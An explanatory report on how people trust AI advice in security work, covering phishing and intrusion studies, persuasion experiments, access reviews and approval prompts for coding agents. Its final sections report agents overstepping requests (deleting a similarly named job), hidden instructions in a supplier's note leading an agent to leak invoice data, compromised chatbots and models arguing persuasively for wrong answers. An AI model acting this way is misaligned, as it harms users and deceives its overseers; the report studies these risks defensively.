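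People didn't need much technical knowledge to reject some of the advice. Five of the six people told to disable the screen lock or set a very long delay distrusted the chatbot, because the risk of leaving a work laptop unlocked is easy to understand. But four of the six who used the bad chatbot for the antivirus task trusted it, although one of those four asked only about brands and so didn't receive its advice to run several antivirus programs at once. That advice is wrong, but it resembles the sensible idea of using several layers of protection.

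Participants' trust in the chatbot also changed for reasons unrelated to the quality of its security advice. One rejected the advice to disable the screen lock but raised their trust rating from two to three out of five, apparently because the chatbot had correctly explained where to find the setting. Another lost trust in the firewall advice only because they had tried to follow it in the wrong program. Lit and colleagues conclude that people confused accurate directions with trustworthy advice. An access reviewer could similarly trust an AI's recommendation because its summary gives the correct job title and last sign-in date, even if the recommendation doesn't follow from them.

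*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could help non-experts with security work. In one task, 34 people judged whether emails were phishing. In the other, 24 people with computer science backgrounds, none of them professional security analysts, judged whether records of network traffic showed an intrusion. Participants judged half of the cases alone and half with a model they could question. The researchers used Llama 2 for the emails and GPT-4 for the network records, both now old models.

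In the harder task, people caught 59% of intrusions alone and 75% with the model, although the model alone caught only 50%. This may be because people and the model missed different attacks. Practice may also have helped, because everyone did the intrusion cases alone first. In the phishing task, where the order varied, the share of phishing emails people caught rose only from 91% to 94%.

The researchers also counted how people responded when the model's advice conflicted with their own answer.

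| Response to advice | Phishing | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Switched from a wrong answer to the model's right one | 14 | 14 |
| Kept a wrong answer despite right advice | 8 | 6 |
| Switched from a right answer to the model's wrong one | 3 | 5 |

In the first two rows, people accepted 64% of useful corrections for phishing and 70% for intrusion (their RAIR). Under-reliance was more common than over-reliance, but people had few opportunities to follow wrong advice, because only 9% of the model's responses about emails and 13% of those about intrusions were wrong. The difference therefore doesn't mean that non-experts are too sceptical. The paper doesn't report how often people kept a right answer despite wrong advice, so their RSR and d' can't be calculated.

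In the phishing task, people's odds of following the model were about 4.8 times as high when it gave a definite verdict as when it hedged. People who know little about the subject may depend more on such cues than experts do, but neither Tariq and colleagues nor Lit and colleagues tested any experts. Professional skill doesn't eliminate over-reliance, because professional analysts in Bono's phishing trial accepted 46% of the wrong "benign" verdicts. That trial used different emails and a different kind of advice, so its rate can't be compared directly with the non-experts' rates.

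### Titles and claimed accuracy

People also judge advice by what they hear about the advisor. Jaquiery and Yeung (*Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, 2024) cite several studies in which advice from experts had more influence than advice from novices. Other early work, including a 2001 study by Janet Sniezek and Lyn Van Swol, found that people trust human advisors more when the advisors are confident and accurate.

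It makes sense to follow an expert whose expertise fits the decision. A security engineer may know exactly what a permission allows but not whether an accountant needs it this month, while the accountant's manager may understand the need but not the permission. An AI described as a security expert could likewise be good at explaining permissions but poor at deciding who needs them.

In the study by Lit and colleagues, participants were told that the chatbot had training in security and that their employer had supplied it. One participant wrote, "I trust it because I was told to use it", even while calling its advice wrong. No group used the same chatbot without the description, so the study can't show how much difference the description made.

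Lit and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ming Yin and colleagues gave people a machine-learning model's predictions about speed dating. The accuracy the researchers claimed for the model affected how much people trusted it, but the effect was much smaller once people had seen the model's actual accuracy. Operators who never find out when access was wrongly granted may have nothing to compare a claimed accuracy with, so the claim could keep influencing them indefinitely.

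A true claim about an AI's accuracy can still be nearly useless. If 98 out of 100 access requests are legitimate, an AI that approves everything is 98% accurate but never identifies a bad request. An operator needs to know what share of legitimate requests the AI approves and what share of illegitimate ones it rejects, which in this case are 100% and 0%.

### Learning from an advisor's record

Jones and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and analysis plans published in advance, to test whether people learn from experience how reliable an advisor is. Depending on the participant's group, the advisor was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In every group, it agreed with the participant's first answer twice and disagreed twice. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its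 answer. In the groups with feedback, participants saw the correct answer after each conversation.

The table shows the share of people who switched in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment and advisor | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: language model | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: language model | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: language model | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
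| 3: language model | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4: language model | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: human | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

The first two experiments had 123 and 128 participants, all psychology students at one American university. The fifth question was one that each participant had been very unsure about, with confidence averaging just over 20%. People followed an advisor with a good record more than one with a bad record, but only when they received feedback.

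The third experiment, with 420 students, is the strongest test of feedback because the researchers randomly assigned people to receive it or not. They also made persuasion harder by having the model always argue for the wrong answer on the fifth question, which was now the one the participant had been most confidently right about, with an average confidence of 95%. With feedback, 67% of people gave in to the model that had previously been right and 21% to the one that had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

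Everyone in the 67% gave up a right answer for a wrong one, so the figure is not evidence of well-placed trust. Feedback had taught them how often the advisor was right, and they applied that lesson to a case where it was wrong. In signal-detection terms, they had learned to set a different acceptance threshold for each advisor, not to tell its good advice from its bad. A long run of sound recommendations could likewise make an operator more likely to accept an AI's next mistaken recommendation to grant access.

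Some participants in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint with the model's answer. Hints persuaded fewer people than conversations did, but the pattern was similar when participants received feedback. In the fifth round, 25% followed a hint from a source that had been right, and 6% followed one from a source that had been wrong. People could therefore learn whether the model's answers were usually right without building a relationship with it through conversation.

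Without feedback, people noticed some of the advisor's mistakes but didn't trust it less afterward. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, people without feedback who disagreed with the model switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. This gives a d' of about 0.9, much higher than in most of the advice experiments described so far. Yet the people who had resisted the always-wrong model were no warier of it in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. An access reviewer who overrules a few odd recommendations may similarly treat each recommendation as an isolated case.

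Many people who judged an advisor unreliable still followed it. In the first experiment, participants rated the always-wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% of them had adopted its answer in the last conversation, after it had been wrong four times in a row. They gave the rating after seeing the correct answer for that conversation, so some of the distrust may have come too late to affect their decision. They had also been very unsure of their own answers, and the researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, but 61% is still high for an advisor with that record.

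The fourth experiment compared language models with human advisors. The researchers recruited American adults online and analysed answers from 263 decision-makers, all of whom received feedback. Across all five conversations, decision-makers ended up with the model's assigned answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. These figures include cases where the advisor and decision-maker agreed from the start. When they disagreed in the first conversation, the figures were 83% and 50%, so the model's advantage didn't depend on a track record.

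A good record helped only the models, perhaps because human advisors often explained even right answers badly. When assigned a right answer, human advisors made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 4.8% for the model. One argued that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". A participant who learned that such an advisor had been right might reasonably have attributed it to luck.

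People were somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong when it came from a human, although the difference was not statistically significant. In the fifth conversation, they accepted 78% of the model's right answers and 63% of its wrong ones, for a d' of about 0.4. For human advisors, the figures were 65% and 33%, for a d' of about 0.8. The model's skill in arguing may have made its wrong answers harder to recognise.

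Nobody told participants whether their advisor was a person or an AI. Of those who had talked to a model, 94% guessed correctly, while those who had talked to a human did no better than chance. Human advisors were about as persuasive whether the participant took them for an AI (51%) or a person (47%). The model's advantage therefore probably came from what it wrote rather than from a belief that AI gives better advice.

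People's trust in the models started high, and bad experiences lowered it. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, before the models had a track record, they persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with them. The always-right model persuaded 90% in the last conversation, which was not a significant increase. A new AI advisor in an access system may have most of its influence from the first day, before anyone has checked its work.

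These percentages probably don't carry over to access decisions. The questions were reasoning puzzles unrelated to the participants' work, and participants earned nothing extra for right answers. The researchers also told the models to be persuasive and allowed them to lie, while a normal access advisor has no such instructions.

However, an attacker could give an advisor such instructions, and people in these experiments were poor at recognising deliberate deception. In the first experiment, participants rated the always-wrong assistant about as likely to be making errors (5.7 out of 7) as to be following instructions to mislead them (5.9). In the study by Lit and colleagues, nobody realised that the chatbot was compromised. The distinction matters because an operator can compensate for an error-prone advisor by checking more of its recommendations, but should stop using a compromised one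 and report it.

### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

Other researchers have found that people can learn about an advisor without feedback. The usual explanation is that they treat agreement with their own opinion as a sign of accuracy. This can work if both are right more often than chance and their errors are independent. If the operator is right with probability a and the advisor with probability b, then on a yes/no question

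agreement rate = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

On a yes-or-no access decision, an operator and an advisor agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, an operator who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate advisor on 62% of cases and with a 60% accurate one on 54%. An operator would need to see many cases to notice such a small difference. Even a perfect advisor would agree with this operator only 70% of the time, so an operator who took the agreement rate as the advisor's accuracy would never discover that the advisor was more accurate than they were.

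People can judge an advisor better if they consider how sure they were of their own answers, as well as whether the advisor agreed. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, propose that people count agreement for more when they are confident. If an operator is rightly 80% sure of an answer and the advisor disagrees, the advisor has a 20% chance of being right. If the operator is only 55% sure, that chance is 45%, so the disagreement is only weak evidence against the advisor. An operator can therefore come to trust an advisor more than themselves if the advisor agrees with their surest answers and questions the doubtful ones.

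Pescetelli and Yeung studied advice in general, using experiments with dots on a screen. In the first, 46 people received advice from four artificial advisors whose errors were independent of the participants' own. Participants trusted the accurate advisors more. This effect did not differ significantly between people who received feedback and people who didn't, but it was weaker without feedback and fell just short of statistical significance when that group was analyzed alone.

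In the second experiment, the researchers made agreement misleading. One advisor was right 80% of the time but agreed with participants 60% of the time, because it usually disagreed when they were wrong. Another was right 60% of the time but agreed 80%, because it tended to repeat their mistakes. It agreed with 79% of participants' right answers and 83% of their wrong ones, so its agreement was a slight sign that the participant had made a mistake.

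Participants without feedback gave higher trust ratings to advisors who agreed with them, whether or not those advisors were accurate. Those with feedback gave accuracy more weight but still preferred advisors who agreed with them. Accuracy had a small effect on how far participants without feedback changed their answers, so their behavior differed slightly more between advisors than their ratings did. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, ratings were usually more sensitive than behavior.

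The apparent conflict between the two sets of experiments may come from their design. Jones and colleagues had every assistant agree with the participant in two of the first four conversations. Half of the answers they selected for those conversations were ones that participants had confidently got wrong. Participants therefore could not use agreement or their own confidence to tell which assistant was better. Those who judged the assistants only by agreement would have trusted them all equally, which is close to what happened without feedback.

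Agreement also affects whom people ask for advice. Jaquiery and Yeung ran nine experiments with 360 participants, who got to know two advisors and then chose between them. When one advisor was accurate and the other tended to agree with the participant, people with feedback overwhelmingly chose the accurate one. People without feedback varied widely, and some preferred the one who agreed. An operator with access to several AI models could similarly come to consult the one that most often confirms their view.

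The danger is greatest when the operator and the AI tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each is right about 90% of access requests. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of requests, and about 1% of those shared decisions are wrong. If their errors are identical, they agree on every request, and 10% of the shared decisions are wrong. An operator without feedback would think the AI in the second case was perfect, even though it could never correct the operator's mistakes. An attacker who learns to write requests that convince both the operator and the AI makes the problem worse, because every successful deception counts as an agreement and adds to the AI's reputation.

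Operators may also come to share an AI's errors by learning from it. In three general advice experiments, Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025, *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*) found that advice, particularly good advice, can improve people's own first estimates on later questions. People didn't need to be told how accurate the advisor was. The researchers also warn that people could pick up a poor advisor's habits. If new access reviewers learn the job by watching an AI's recommendations, they may come to agree with it more because they have adopted its standards, including its mistakes.

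### What operators can learn from access decisions

People don't use advice perfectly even when they get full feedback. In the first experiment by Zonca and colleagues, participants had to learn about their advisors from the results of each trial. Advice raised their accuracy from 42% to 51% on average, but the best possible use of it would have raised accuracy further. They gained most (16 percentage points) from an advisor who was more accurate than they were, and nothing from one who was less accurate.

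Operators making access decisions get much less feedback than this, and the feedback is biased. Suppose an organisation tries two AI advisors on 1,000 requests each, and operators follow every recommendation. The lenient advisor causes 60 wrong grants and 10 wrong refusals, while the strict one causes 20 wrong grants and 50 wrong refusals, so each makes 70 mistakes. If complaints reveal 90% of wrong refusals but only 5% of wrong grants are ever found, operators will learn of 12 of the lenient advisor's mistakes and 46 of the strict one's.

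The lenient advisor appears almost four times as reliable. But if a wrong grant does ten times as much harm as a wrong refusal, the lenient advisor has caused 610 units of harm and the strict one 250. Operators relying on their own experience would therefore choose the worse advisor. The figures are invented, but the same reversal can happen whenever the more harmful kind of mistake is also the less visible one.

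Complaints can also lead operators to reject good recommendations. After dealing with several angry colleagues, an operator may start to overrule an AI's refusals because of algorithm aversion while still accepting its approvals, which would increase the number of requests wrongly granted.

To correct this bias, an organisation could investigate a random sample of approvals, whether or not anyone has complained. If 5% of an AI's approvals are wrong, checking 60 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. Investigators would need evidence that the operator and the AI didn't have, such as a conversation with the requester's manager. If they only reread the ticket, they may repeat the original error and record the approval as correct.

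A single accuracy figure from such checks could still mislead. Suppose 950 of 1,000 approvals are for routine access, where the AI is right 99% of the time, and 50 are for administrator rights, where it is right 70% of the time, giving an overall accuracy of nearly 98%. A random sample of 60 approvals would include about three for administrator rights, and there is a 34% chance that all three would be correct. An operator who saw that result could reasonably trust the AI more and then accept its wrong advice on the most dangerous requests. Similarly, 67% of participants in the third experiment by Jones and colleagues gave in to a model with a perfect record. The organisation would need to check more administrator approvals and report their accuracy separately.

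## Access reviews and sign-in policies

Access reviews exist partly to catch wrongly granted permissions that nobody complains about. Researchers who analysed one large company's records found that reviewers revoked about one permission in 80, while experts estimate that more than one in five is unnecessary in a typical organisation. Researchers have tried to help reviewers with better screens and preselected answers, and Microsoft has tested an AI agent that advises administrators on sign-in policies.

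### From data to decision

An access review starts with the personnel system's record of who works in the organisation and in which job, and each application's list of accounts and their permissions. Identity-management software matches the accounts to employees and lists each employee's permissions. It sends each permission to a reviewer responsible for it, usually the employee's manager or the application's administrator, who decides whether the employee should keep it. The software or an administrator then withdraws the permissions the reviewer rejected.

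Kern's *Contributions to Data Quality in IAM* (2026) reprints a 2021 security study that Sebastian Groll led. A European company with more than 15,000 employees gave the researchers the record of one quarterly access review. The company asked 855 reviewers for 71,464 decisions, an average of about 84 each. They kept 67,116 permissions (93.9%), removed 887 (1.2%) and left 3,461 (4.8%) undecided.

For *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024) asked ten identity-management professionals what share of permissions in mid-sized and large organisations the holders don't need. The average answer was 22.8%. At that rate, about 16,300 of the company's permissions would have been unnecessary, and the reviewers would have removed at most 5% of those.

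This comparison may exaggerate how badly the reviewers did. The company held reviews every quarter, so earlier ones may already have removed many excessive permissions. The 22.8% is also only an estimate. Seven of the ten professionals were consultants or engineers, who may mostly see organisations that need help.

However, the company's record does contain definite mistakes. The researchers trained a simple model on each reviewer's decisions to predict how they would judge other permissions. For each permission a reviewer had kept, the other reviewers' models voted on whether to keep it. Votes counted for more when a model had been trained on more decisions about similar employees and permissions. The method flagged 33 approvals among 36,181 decisions about one large application, and experts confirmed that 30 of the 33 were wrong.

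The researchers chose strict settings to keep the list short, so the 30 errors are not a full count. Some had an organisational cause. A manager had removed most of the permissions of two employees who had left the company, but a system administrator who didn't know they had left approved the remaining four permissions. In other cases, reviewers had apparently pressed the wrong button or decided too quickly.

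An early version of the method recommended keeping almost all permissions, because nearly all the decisions it had learned from were approvals. Any AI that learns from past reviews could have this problem. If reviewers have been approving permissions without checking them, the AI will learn to recommend approval.

### Five difficulties for reviewers

From interviews for *To authorize or not authorize*, Pooya Jaferian and colleagues identified five difficulties with access reviews. One is scale, since a large organisation can have hundreds of thousands of permissions to review. Another is technical complexity. A manager may be unable to tell from a permission's name what it allows, and Baumer and colleagues note that reviewers who have to guess tend to keep the access.

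The third difficulty is frequency, because reviews keep interrupting people whose main job is something else. Some organisations that need only one review a year hold four, in case too few people take part in one of them. The fourth is human error, which is common when people make so many decisions by hand. The last is exceptional cases, such as an employee who is covering for a colleague on leave or needs temporary access for a training course.

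An AI recommendation can save a reviewer time on a long list, and a plain-language description can explain an obscure permission. But exceptional cases are harder for a system that compares employees with their peers, because someone covering for a colleague in another team will seem to have excessive access. A reviewer who doesn't understand the permission also can't easily tell when the advice is wrong.

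Jaferian and colleagues designed a screen called AuthzMap to give reviewers more context, including people's jobs, their access rights and the history of the access policy. In their 340-person comparison with two commercial systems, AuthzMap mainly saved effort and did little for accuracy. (A thesis by Jaferian, *User-centered design of identity and access management systems*, gives the number of participants as 430.)

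### Preselected answers

A preselected default is a choice already filled in on the screen that stands unless the reviewer changes it. The experts whom Baumer and colleagues interviewed expected it to help greatly with scale and frequency. But they gave it the worst possible rating for its effect on human error and on decisions by people who lack knowledge, because they feared reviewers would accept the default without thinking. Four of the ten experts questioned whether it would comply with the rules on access reviews.

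Baumer and colleagues then tested preselection in a security study with 102 participants at a German university, mostly students of business informatics and IT security. Each played the head of a marketing department and reviewed 160 permissions, half of them necessary and half excessive. A one-page document described the employees' work in enough detail to judge every permission. For example, graphic designers needed Photoshop, and a trainee had moved from the design team to the social media team.

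The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups of 34. One group saw "approve" preselected for every permission, another saw "remove", and the third had to choose without a preselection. The researchers measured quality mainly by balanced accuracy, the average of two rates: the share of necessary permissions that employees have, and the share of unnecessary permissions that they don't have.

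The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published averages.

| Preselected answer | Average time | Permissions kept | Balanced accuracy | Excessive permissions removed | Necessary permissions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 minutes | 57.8% | 91.9% | 60 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| Approve | 19 minutes | 58.7% | 92.3% | 59 of 80 | 7 of 80 |
| Remove | 21 minutes | 51.8% | 89.4% | 64 of 80 | 13 of 80 |

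These balanced accuracy scores are less impressive than they look because they include 232 unnecessary permissions that the employees had never had and the participants never saw. A participant who approved everything would therefore have scored 87.2%, the same as before anyone made a decision.

The measure also penalises removing a necessary permission 3.9 times as heavily as failing to remove an unnecessary one. There were only 80 necessary permissions but 312 unnecessary ones, so each mistake about a necessary permission has a larger effect on its rate. Most security teams would weight the second error more heavily. When all 160 decisions are counted equally, each group was right about 82% or 83% of the time. Baumer and colleagues found no significant difference in quality between the groups.

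The "remove" default mainly changed the mix of errors. People given this default removed about four or five more excessive permissions than the group with no preselection, but also about five more necessary ones. Their response bias c, calculated with "keep" as the positive response, was about −0.1, compared with −0.3 without a preselection, so they were less inclined to keep access. Their d', which measures how well they told necessary permissions from excessive ones, was 1.8, compared with 2.0. One participant in the "remove" group removed everything, which accounts for about two of the five extra wrong removals and much of the difference in d'.

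The value of this trade depends on how many permissions are excessive. If a real review had 1,000 permissions and 228 were excessive, the same change in behaviour would remove about 13 more excessive permissions and 50 more necessary ones. Preselecting "remove" would then be worthwhile only if leaving an excessive permission in place did about four times as much harm as removing a necessary one. If only 5% of the permissions were excessive, it would have to do about 22 times as much harm. Wrong removals are easier to notice and reverse than excessive permissions left in place, but an organisation would still have to deal with many of them.

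Preselecting "approve" hardly changed how many permissions people kept. Baumer and colleagues suggest that reviewers may already favor keeping access because it is the status quo. Even with nothing preselected, participants kept 57.8% of the permissions when they should have kept 50%, although no real colleague would have complained about a removal.

Both defaults seem to have saved time, perhaps partly because people who agreed with the preselected answer didn't have to click. The seven minutes saved with "approve" come to less than three seconds per permission. People with a preselection also reported less mental effort and frustration, although in pairwise comparisons only the difference between "remove" and no preselection was significant.

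Across all participants, time had no significant correlation with quality. But the six who finished within six minutes had an average balanced accuracy of 77.1%, which is worse than approving everything. Participants also judged their own work fairly well, and their ratings had a correlation of about 0.6 with balanced accuracy. Baumer and colleagues therefore suggest asking real reviewers to rate their work. These ratings may be less informative in practice, because few reviewers have a document that settles every case.

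### Simulating right and wrong recommendations

A default that is the same for every permission gives reviewers no information about individual cases. To estimate the effect of recommendations that vary by case, Baumer and colleagues regrouped the decisions they had already collected.

The correct preselection was "approve" for the 80 necessary permissions and "remove" for the 80 excessive ones. The researchers simulated a review in which every preselection was right by combining the first group's decisions about necessary permissions with the second group's decisions about excessive ones. They used the remaining decisions to simulate a review in which every preselection was wrong.

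Balanced accuracy was 93.1% with the right preselections and 88.5% with the wrong ones. By calculation, people decided correctly in about 86% of cases with right preselections, 79% with wrong ones and 82% with none. Right preselections therefore prevented only about a fifth of the mistakes people would otherwise have made, while wrong ones led people to make mistakes in about 4% of the decisions they would otherwise have got right.

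Most participants overruled a preselection that conflicted with the document, so the experts' fear that reviewers would adopt the default was exaggerated for this group. But participants also overruled correct preselections, and about 14% of decisions were still wrong in the simulation where every preselection was correct. If reviewers often reject good advice, a more accurate recommender will improve their decisions less than its accuracy suggests.

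Real recommendations could have a much larger effect than the experiment's preselections. Participants saw the same answer preselected on every row, never a set that was all right or all wrong, and could easily work out that it meant nothing. People have good reason to follow a recommendation that differs from row to row and is usually right. Bono's phishing analysts, whose AI was usually right, accepted 46% of its wrong "benign" verdicts.

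The experiment also differed from a real review. It had no AI, the participants were students, and half of the permissions were excessive, far more than even the experts expect in practice. The only reward was a chance to win a €100 gift card. Two of the four authors worked for Nexis, which makes the review software used in the experiment. The data and analysis code are public, so others can check the results.

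The student participants removed about three quarters of the excessive permissions even without a preselection, while the company's reviewers removed 1.2% of all permissions. The difference can't be attributed to any one cause, but the students had a clear description of everyone's work and no colleagues to upset. Organisations might improve reviews more by giving reviewers clear descriptions of people's work than by changing the preselected answer.

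### Microsoft's trial of a sign-in policy agent

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025) tested Microsoft's AI agent for sign-in policies with 162 freelance identity administrators, who worked on the simulated data of a small organisation. The researchers randomly assigned 79 to use the agent's suggestions and 83 to work without the agent. Both groups could search the web and use other AI tools. Most participants (129) reported more than three years in the field.

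In the first task, participants had to find two overlapping policies that the organisation could merge. The second was to identify which policies from a list of standard security policies were missing. The third was to plan a gradual rollout of a policy that blocks outdated sign-in methods, starting with small, low-risk groups. The fourth was to find new users whom the existing policies didn't cover and add them to the right policy. The maximum score on each task was 1.

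| Task | Average score without the agent | Average score with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping policies | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Find missing baseline policies | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Plan a gradual introduction | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Add new users | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Total | 1.80 | 2.66 |

The total score was 48% higher with the agent. Bono and colleagues also report that the agent saved 43% of the time, based on an estimate of how long the group without it would have needed to reach the same accuracy. Participants actually took an average of about 40 minutes with the agent and 62 without it, a difference of 35%.

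For the missing policies, the researchers used F1, which combines the share of real gaps that a person finds (recall) with the share of the reported gaps that are real (precision):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A score of 1 means that someone found every gap and reported no false ones. Someone who reports no false gaps but finds only 30% of the real ones scores 0.46, as does someone who finds every gap but is right about only 30% of those reported. Missed gaps leave the organisation exposed, while false reports create unnecessary work and might lock people out. The average scores don't show which mistake was more common, only that administrators with the agent were still far from a complete and correct list.

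The low score of 0.15 without the agent may partly reflect a lack of effort. Participants in that group averaged only four and a half minutes on the task, and the researchers had expected some of them to give up on difficult questions. Payment depended on speed as well as accuracy. An administrator responsible for a real organisation would probably spend longer looking for gaps in its security.

The trial is good evidence that the agent helped people complete these tasks, but it can't show whether they examined its suggestions. Unlike Bono's phishing trial, it included no deliberately wrong advice, and Bono and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure over-reliance. They also don't report how well the agent's suggestions would have scored on their own.

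Assuming that the agent's suggestion was right in the task of adding new users, the rise from 0.49 to 0.76 means that it corrected about 53% of the people who would otherwise have failed. This is an estimate of RAIR, the share of useful corrections that people accept. There is no matching estimate of RSR, the share of right answers that they would have kept if the agent had been wrong. If participants would have copied any plausible suggestion, the agent could cause serious harm when it made a mistake.

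The participants also couldn't change any policies, so a mistake could not lock anyone out. All three researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells the agent. In the product, the agent can create new policies in report-only mode by itself, although organisations can require an administrator's review first. An administrator who finds a policy already drafted may be more inclined to keep it, as the students were with existing permissions, but the trial did not test this.

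### Recommendations in current products

Several companies now include approve or revoke recommendations in their access review software. Okta, which sells software for managing sign-ins and access, generates its recommendations with machine learning. According to Okta's *Governance analyzer*, reviewers can also see the reasons for concern or reassurance, marked with yellow warnings and green ticks. The recommendations depend on how recently someone used the access, earlier review decisions, how the person got the access and whether their job details have changed since the last approval.

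Separation-of-duties rules stop one person from holding conflicting powers, such as creating and approving the same payment. If someone's permissions break one of these rules, the system always recommends revoking access, and this overrides its other rules. The reviewer still has to work out which of the conflicting permissions to remove.

Some of the other signals are weaker than their icons suggest. A yellow warning can mean that someone hasn't used their access for more than 90 days, or that they used it less recently than average. Even if everyone used the application this week, some people will have used it less recently than average. A reviewer who sees only the colour can't tell an abandoned permission from one used a few days ago.

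A green tick can mean that the last reviewer approved the access. This is useful if that person checked it, but it also makes unchecked approvals look like evidence. The system administrator who approved access for the two departed employees could have created such ticks for the next review. The next reviewer would then be relying on a mistake, and several rounds of approval could look like independent confirmation even though nobody had examined the case.

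Oracle's *Perform Access Reviews* describes recommendations for each item, with a link to the supporting information. Reviewers can approve low-risk items in bulk, which saves time but makes the accuracy of the risk rating more important. They can grant a permission indefinitely or until a chosen date. If they revoke access, the software automatically sends the instruction to the connected system, so a wrong recommendation can take effect quickly.

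Microsoft's standard review screen checks for recent sign-ins and can also use machine learning to estimate, from the organisation's reporting structure, whether someone belongs in a group. Microsoft warned that its Access Review Agent, now withdrawn, could give different recommendations from the standard screen, so a reviewer could get conflicting advice about the same permission. The agent could also handle only reviews with 35 or fewer decisions, although long lists are one of the main reasons reviewers need help.

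Okta tells reviewers to use its advice alongside their own judgment and disclaims liability for decisions they base on it. None of the documentation for these Okta, Oracle and Microsoft features gives an error rate, so customers can't tell from it how often an "approve" or a "revoke" recommendation is wrong, or whether the recommendations work better for some kinds of access than others.

A vendor couldn't calculate these rates just by comparing its recommendations with reviewers' decisions. In the company that Groll and colleagues studied, a system that recommended "approve" every time would have matched 98.7% of the completed decisions without identifying any excessive permissions. Measuring the real errors would require independent checks on a sample of approvals.

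## Approving an AI agent's requests one by one

Managers can put off an access review, but a permission prompt appears in the middle of a task, and the agent waits until the operator answers. Most of the evidence on these prompts comes from coding agents, which write software and run commands on a programmer's own computer, sometimes hundreds in one session. The studies of prompts described here are all security studies.

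### A request that is also a recommendation

The agent chooses an action before the prompt appears, so its request is also advice to approve, even if the prompt contains only a command and two buttons. The agent never advises refusal, because it doesn't request actions it has decided against. Its advice is therefore the same for safe and dangerous commands, and operators have to tell them apart by reading the request.

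Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's coding agent, gives four reasons why such an agent might attempt something dangerous. The agent may go further than the user wanted, misjudge what an action will affect, follow malicious instructions hidden in a file or web page, or pursue a goal of its own. Going too far is hard to spot because the action looks like sensible problem-solving. In one example, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. The deletion command would have looked normal to an operator who didn't check whose job it was.

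Agents also explain their actions, and can do so persuasively. Anthropic built an automated check for Claude Code that uses a language model to decide whether to block an action. The check reads the user's instructions and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because the engineers didn't want the agent to persuade it to make a bad decision. When they included the agent's messages and the results of its earlier actions, the check performed worse. Human operators can usually read those messages. The engineers tested only a machine reviewer, but the language models in the experiments by Jones and colleagues also persuaded many people to choose wrong answers.

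### What the operator sees

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. They consider this the least informative case, because the operator has to work out what the command will do.

A person approving an agent's command cannot always tell what it will do. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, give the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. A command that builds a program can also run code from a malicious component, which might copy the programmer's login key. In another example, a user asked OpenAI's agent Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex showed a string of linked commands and offered to stop asking about "sed -i", a command that edits files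 directly. A user who accepted that offer would be approving later edits without seeing them.

Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. They judged that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt was uninformative (a few reports involved both). People post such reports when something has gone wrong or they have found a weakness, so the counts don't show how often prompts fail.

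Where the researchers could tell, the user noticed the harm from a wrong grant immediately in 83% of cases, later in 10% and not at all in 8%. In 40% of cases where they could judge recovery, at least some of the loss was permanent. The true share of unnoticed harm is probably higher, because people can't report what they haven't noticed. Most of the reports' information about silent theft of passwords and keys comes from security researchers.

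Even an exact description of the action may not be enough for an operator to judge a request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the operator could find the problem only by tracing where the file's contents came from.

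The researchers tested this kind of request on 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions. Half the requests were malicious. With a conventional prompt, volunteers approved 91.7% of the safe requests and 55.0% of the unsafe ones, which gives a d' of 1.26 and a c of −0.75. They could tell the requests apart to some extent, but they approved too readily to stop most of the unsafe ones. Another group saw the user's original restriction, the relevant history and a statement of the action's combined effect. That group approved 85.8% of the safe requests and 24.2% of the unsafe ones, for a d' of 1.77 and a c of −0.19.

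People with the fuller screen were clearly less ready to approve. They may also have been better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, but each group had only 20 people, and the difference in d' is less than twice its standard error even if every decision is treated as independent. Decisions took longer with the fuller screen, a median of 33.2 seconds against 16.3. At those rates, 200 prompts would take about 111 minutes instead of 54.

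### Rare danger, repeated prompts and interruptions

Half the requests in that experiment were malicious, so the volunteers had good reason to look closely. In ordinary use, nearly all requests are probably harmless. Psychologists have studied how such rarity affects people who search pictures for a target without any advice. When Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of pictures with a target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of targets instead of 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that radiologists and airport security staff are susceptible too, despite their training.

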